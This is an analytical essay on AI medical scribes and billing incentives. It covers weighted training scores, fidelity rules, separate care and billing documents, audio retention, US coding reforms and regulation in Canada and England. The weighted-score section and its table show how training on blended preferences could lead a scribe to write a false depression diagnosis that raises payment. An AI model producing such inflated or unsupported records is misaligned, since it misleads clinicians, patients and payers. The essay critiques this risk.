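If the hypothesis is right, the false lines most likely to survive are those that support the bill and carry little legal risk, such as a normal ear exam. LLM judges are fairly good at detecting invented content, so software could find many of these lines even if doctors leave them in. But the hospital would have little financial reason to look for them.

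Researchers could test the hypothesis by adapting the planted-error experiment. Doctors would see actors posing as patients, then immediately review draft notes of those visits containing planted false statements of equal length and prominence. Half of the false statements would support a higher payment. If doctors deleted 60% of the statements that didn't affect payment but only 40% of those that raised it, inattention alone couldn't explain the difference. Including salaried doctors, whose pay doesn't depend on the visit level, would help show whether money was the reason.

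## One note for every reader, or separate documents

Doctors miss many of the errors in a draft note, so a lot depends on what the scribe was built to write. The note's four readers want different things, and a vendor can handle this in three broad ways. It can combine their preferences, giving each reader a weight. It can require every statement to be true to the visit and let preferences decide only what to include and how to word it. Or it can keep one checked record of the visit and write separate documents from it for care, the patient and billing.

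### Blending preferences by weight

A blend is the easiest to build, because training already runs on scores. Each reader rates a draft, the vendor multiplies each rating (*r*) by that reader's weight (*w*), and the model learns to write drafts with a high total:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄

Jhaveri and colleagues suggested something similar when they proposed reweighting claims to suit a customer. In an invented example, the readers of the blood-pressure note rate, out of ten, three ways of handling the woman's low mood, and the practice judges its billing staff on revenue.

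| Wording | Next clinician | Patient | Billing staff | Payer | Total, equal weights | Total, billing at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low since sister's death, not yet assessed for depression" | 10 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| "Major depressive disorder, moderate" | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

With these ratings, the true sentence scores much higher when the weights are equal, but the false diagnosis scores higher once billing has more than 55% of the weight. Few hospitals would admit to such a weighting, but a hospital that renews its contract mainly because revenue rose is giving billing a heavy weight, even if nobody wrote it down. In a blended score, a false statement only lowers the total, and a large enough gain on another rating can offset that.

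The low sodium is easier to describe for every reader in one note because their needs are compatible. "Mild hyponatraemia (sodium 133), probably from the diuretic; repeat in two weeks" gives the next clinician the number, the coder a diagnosis and the payer evidence that the doctor acted on it.

Even fair weights can produce a bad note, because an average favours lines that everyone likes a little. Suppose the doctor had said the warning about SSRIs aloud and the template had room for one more line. The next clinician rates the warning 10. The other three readers rate it 0, including the patient, who has no reason to know what it means. If all four rate a line about cutting down on wine 4, the note would include that line instead, because the warning averages only 2.5.

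### Making fidelity a minimum requirement

A fidelity requirement rules out the false claim of depression however the preferences are weighted. The vendor rejects any draft containing a statement that the recording, the chart or the doctor's own additions don't support, then uses preferences to choose among the rest. The doctor's additions have to count as support, or the requirement would also rule out the SSRI warning she typed in.

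Several descriptions of the woman's mood would pass, including "not yet assessed for depression" and "patient mentioned low mood". For the sodium, "probably the diuretic" would pass, but "hyponatraemia due to diuretic" would fail because it is too certain. Whether the word "hyponatraemia" passes depends on how much inference the rule allows, and Vachhani and colleagues' error counts showed that this choice matters a great deal. A workable rule would have the scribe write "sodium 133" and ask the doctor what it represents, as hospital documentation specialists already must.

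The requirement can't settle what to omit in the same way, because every note has to leave something out. Fox and colleagues' lists averaged about 38 facts per consultation. If a note has room for 20 of them, there are more than 33 billion possible selections, and all of them could be faithful, even if some left out the sodium and others the low mood. Most of the scribes Ontario approved missed mental-health details in at least one test, and a rule against unsupported statements would not have prevented those omissions.

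A vendor could add a short list of facts that no note may omit, such as allergies, changes of medicine, abnormal results and answers about self-harm. A list based on possible harm to the patient is easier to defend than one based on readers' tastes, and software is much better at checking for named facts than at judging whether anything is missing. But someone still has to decide what goes on the list. It would include the sodium but probably not the sister's death, which the patient might care about most. Adding everything that could matter to anyone would bring back note bloat.

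### Writing separate documents from one record

To produce separate documents, the software would first list the facts of the visit and link each to its source, such as a moment in the recording, a test result or something the doctor typed. The doctor would check the list and make any diagnoses. The software would then write a care note, a patient's version and a bill, using only what was on the list. The table shows how all three approaches would handle the low mood and the low sodium.

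| Approach | Low mood | Low sodium |
|---|---|---|
| Blend, equal weights | Low since sister's death, not yet assessed for depression | Mild hyponatraemia (133), probably from the diuretic; repeat in two weeks |
| Blend, billing at 60% | Major depressive disorder, moderate | Hyponatraemia due to diuretic |
| Fidelity requirement | Any true wording, or nothing | Any true wording, or nothing |
| Separate care note | Low since sister's death, no thoughts of self-harm, not yet assessed for depression | Sodium 133, probably the diuretic; repeat in two weeks; check before starting an SSRI |
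| Separate patient's version | You have had a hard time since your sister died, and we will talk about it next time | Your old tablet has probably lowered your sodium a little; please have the test again |
| Separate bill | No diagnosis of depression | Hyponatraemia, if the doctor has made that diagnosis |

Vendors have already built much of this. ASPE, the US health department's policy research office, says scribes now produce coding suggestions, referral letters and after-visit summaries. But a product can generate all of these straight from the transcript, without a list that the doctor has checked.

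Writing for two readers at once may make a note longer. *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* includes interviews with clinicians whose patients had started reading their notes. Seven wrote in more detail, and five added explanations that colleagues didn't need. One would normally have written just "Dose increased" for a colleague. These are a few clinicians' accounts of their own writing, and the longer notes may well have been worthwhile for the patients. Still, a separate version would give the patient the explanation without adding it to the colleague's note.

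Giving patients a separate, friendlier version would not make the care note private, because US patients would still have a right to read the care note. If a doctor suspects that a patient drinks more than she admits and writes this for a colleague, the patient can still read it. She may feel worse finding it there after reading a version that left it out.

Separate documents can also contradict one another. The patient's version might say that her tests were fine while the care note includes a request to repeat them. If she reports that one document names the wrong knee, somebody has to correct the others as well. Review also takes longer. At the 45 seconds a document estimated in one emergency department, a doctor with 20 patients would need 15 minutes to read one note per patient and 45 minutes to read three documents per patient. A doctor who checked only the list would save that time,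 but software would then have to compare each document with the list. That is a more promising job for an LLM judge than reviewing an ordinary note, because the list already contains the facts to look for.

### Would the billing version drift?

A document written only for payment has no clinical reader to object to exaggeration. Federal auditors found that two Medicare Advantage plans received almost $180 million in overpayments over two years from exaggerating members' health needs (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). The audits concern insurers' reporting, not scribes, but the temptation would be similar. Hannah Neprash told NIHCM that some scribe vendors already advertise an ability to maximise the number and severity of recorded diagnoses.

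The obvious safeguard is to let the billing version select from the checked record but never add to it, and to link each code to the fact and clinical judgement behind it so that an auditor can trace it. This would stop the software from turning "low mood" into depression at the billing stage. The hospital would still have an incentive to add diagnoses, so the pressure would move to the checked record, where a prompt might persuade the doctor to accept "hyponatraemia" for a harmless result that needed no action. Separate documents therefore still need a rule about who may suggest diagnoses, and when.

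### Keeping the recording as evidence

All of these checks are stronger if the recording is kept. The random audits that Dai and colleagues want depend on it, and Gail Raphael went to court for her recording. The transcript is a weaker substitute because it contains the speech recogniser's mistakes. If the software mishears a drug's name, the error will appear in both the transcript and the note, and only the recording can reveal it.

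Where the recording is kept also matters. Shryock recounts a hypothetical from Sarah Matt in which a note containing a detail nobody discussed surfaces in a malpractice suit two years later, when the vendor may no longer exist. If the vendor had the only copy of the audio, it could have disappeared with the company.

Keeping the audio raises serious privacy objections. A note can leave out an embarrassing remark that has no medical use, but a recording contains everything, including what a relative said. The Auditor General of Ontario describes a 2024 hospital breach in which a former staff member's unapproved transcription tool recorded patient information discussed at a meeting and automatically sent notes to current and former staff. Patients may also say less if they know the clinic will keep the audio for years. The imagined patient who withheld a question about mushrooms feared being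 recorded at all.

A clinic could delete recordings after a month or two unless the patient or doctor asked it to keep one. That would give a patient who reads her note promptly time to challenge it, and would limit how much a thief could steal. But it wouldn't help with a lawsuit two years later. For research and payment audits, the clinic could keep a small random sample, with patients' consent, to measure how often notes are wrong. It could also keep only the seconds of audio that support each fact in the note, but those clips can't show what the note left out.

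### What happened when payment changed

Payers could instead stop rewarding particular wording. The US tried this in January 2021, when the length of the history and examination stopped counting towards the billing level of an office visit. Reformers hoped notes would get shorter.

Billing changed almost immediately under the new rules. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a study of more than 300,000 clinicians who used Epic's records. By April 2021, level 5 visits had risen from about 8% to 10% of the total, but notes were about as long as before. The share of dermatology visits billed at level 4 rose from 22% to 34%. The change was even larger in hand surgery, where level 4 visits rose from 7.8% in spring 2019 to 50.5% in spring 2021, according to *Outpatient Visit Current Procedural Terminology Code Level Selection Trends in Hand Surgery*, which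 covers 34,593 visits. The pandemic may have changed which patients came, but hand conditions can't have become that much harder to treat in two years. The jump isn't proof of upcoding, because the new rules may have recognised work that the old ones undervalued.

The reform explains less of the long national rise in visit levels. Bartelt, Piff and colleagues (2023), in *More New and Existing Patient Visits Coded at Level-of-Service Four*, examined 368 million visits. For new patients, the level 4 share rose from 33.3% just before the reform to 45.1% in June 2023. For established patients, it rose about two points a year before the reform, from 39.3% in January 2017 to 47.0% in December 2020, and then only about 1.3 points a year, to 50.3% in June 2023. Schwartz, Claxton and colleagues (2023), in *Outpatient Visits Are Growing More Complex*, found that levels had been rising since 2004 among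 people with private insurance from large employers, even for common problems such as headaches and urinary infections.

Meanwhile, notes kept growing. Epic Research's *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain Bloated* reports that average length rose 8.1% across 1.7 billion notes, from 4,628 characters in May 2020 to 5,002 in April 2023. ACDIS's *Use of SmartTools and copy/paste increased ‘note bloat’ by 8%, study finds* adds that the time spent on each note fell from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes, as you would expect if software supplied more of the text. Epic Research also found that notes got shorter at organisations that cut back on copying and on tools that insert text from elsewhere in the chart. Those organisations may have been trying to shorten notes in other ways too, but the finding suggests that shortening notes requires changing the tools as well as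 the payment rule.

*Physician Electronic Health Record Use* measured documentation time directly for 18,392 physicians in four specialties. Time per visit eventually fell by only 7 to 16 seconds, continuing a slight decline that had begun before the reform.

Doctors nevertheless felt some relief. In *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025) surveyed 87 primary-care doctors at UCSF, 84% of whom said they spent less time and effort on the review of systems, the checklist of symptoms that the old rules had rewarded. On a scale from 1 (writing mainly for billing) to 10 (writing mainly for care), the average among the 56 who answered both surveys rose from 5.70 to 6.30. Measured writing time fell by only about a minute per visit, from 31.5 minutes, and doctors whose time fell more didn't report greater relief. The study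 had no comparison group, and the American Medical Association, which helped design the reform, paid for the study and employed some of its authors.

An editorial from the association, described in Medical Xpress' *New AMA billing guidelines may not yet ease burden of EHR time* (2022), argues that length and time are imperfect measures of the burden on doctors. That is reasonable for the clinician writing the note, but the next clinician still has to read the extra text, however little effort it took to produce.

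AI scribes could repeat this pattern. *For the record* reports that several studies found doctors spent less time on their notes while the notes grew longer. If a vendor trains a scribe on notes from before 2021, or on later notes written the same way, the scribe may keep listing many normal findings even though no payer offers a higher visit level for them.

### Could payment stop depending on the note?

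If payment depended only on time, the wording of a diagnosis would not affect the visit level. The eighteen-minute blood-pressure visit would be billed as a 99212, not a 99214, whether the doctor wrote "sodium 133" or "hyponatraemia". Miksanek, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Time-Based Billing With Evaluation and Management Revenue for Outpatient Visits*, compared the two methods under the 2021 rules. Billing by decisions paid more for return visits of 10 or 15 minutes, while billing by time paid more for longer ones. Time-only payment would therefore penalise doctors who solve problems quickly and reward those who take longer. It would also give doctors a reason to exaggerate their minutes, although the recording's time stamps would make some exaggeration easier to detect.

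A fixed payment per patient removes the reward for a higher visit level, but if the payer adds risk adjustment, the false depression diagnosis raises the payment again. A payer could limit this by basing more of the adjustment on age, past hospital stays or other facts that a note can't easily change, though it would then predict some patients' needs less well.

It is hard to tell whether scribes behave differently where payment doesn't depend on the note. A fair test would give the same product to similar doctors under different payment systems, but the existing evidence is indirect. Michael Weiner and colleagues found unsupported content in notes from Veterans Affairs clinics, where doctors are salaried. Scribes also invented examinations in the consultations Fox and colleagues studied, none of which were billed. Payment can't be the immediate cause of those errors, but it may have contributed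 indirectly if the models learned from notes that people wrote for American billing.

Canada's experience gives another reason for caution. C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) describes a national programme that gave primary-care clinicians a scribe free for a year and has covered more than 11.5 million visits. About 80% of clinicians reported that their mental load fell significantly, and roughly three-quarters reported saving time. The evaluation, as described there, concentrates on clinicians' experience, so it can't show whether coding changed. Vendors are already adding billing support to these products, which suggests that a scribe bought to reduce paperwork may come to serve billing as well.

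### The rules that set a minimum

US federal policy has so far dealt with scribes partly through payment. In July 2026, CMS proposed giving doctors credit in a Medicare quality programme for certain uses of AI. One example, according to HCC Buddy, was "AI-generated notes with clinician review". The credit would start with doctors' performance in 2027 and affect their payments in 2029. Clinician review is a weak minimum requirement unless somebody tests it, as the experiment with planted errors showed.

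The same proposal asked for ideas on reforming how procedure codes are written and valued (Hananoki, Bucshon and Franco, 2026, *CMS Issues CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule*). CMS issued the final 2027 fee schedule on 4 November, presenting it as a way to curb waste. The request changes no codes by itself, but it is the more relevant step for scribes and coding because the codes determine which words in a note affect payment.

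In Canada, AI scribes generally fall outside the rules for medical devices, according to a participant in the C.D. Howe Institute meeting. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that vendors require users to confirm that they have reviewed the note. This would create a clearer record of responsibility, but a doctor could still click to confirm without reading the note.

England's requirements are more detailed. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) describes the first version, from April 2025, which told organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, complete the health service's safety documents and assess the risks to patients' data. That June, NHS England told providers not to use scribes that failed its standards. According to SSLMCs, which represents family doctors, the notice makes the organisation or clinician using a non-compliant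 scribe liable for it.

The second version, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, requires users to approve a scribe's output before anyone acts on it and requires organisations to keep auditing accuracy. Software is probably a medical device if it summarises speech, but probably not if it only transcribes it. NHS England expects suppliers to register at least as Class 1, the lowest-risk class, which is a modest barrier because manufacturers can generally certify Class 1 software themselves. Suppliers also certify themselves for the national registry, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. Ontario similarly relies on vendors' declarations, but NHS England also tells buyers to check a product's device status independently.

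NHS England tells buyers to ask how long the supplier keeps audio and transcripts, and to plan for the cost of patients requesting their data. UK law generally lets people ask for a copy of personal data that an organisation still holds, so an English patient may have a better chance than Raphael of getting the audio if the clinic hasn't deleted it. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that clinics don't need explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's own care, but must be open about it. Being open helps patients only if they can refuse the scribe without losing care. One participant at the Canadian meeting described a doctor who declined to see a patient because the patient didn't want the scribe.

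NHS England also names missing critical information as a clinical hazard, so its minimum covers omissions as well as fabrications. Each organisation has to record its own hazards and decide how to control them. A safety officer reviewing the blood-pressure visit would surely count the sodium as critical, but two careful officers could disagree about the low mood.
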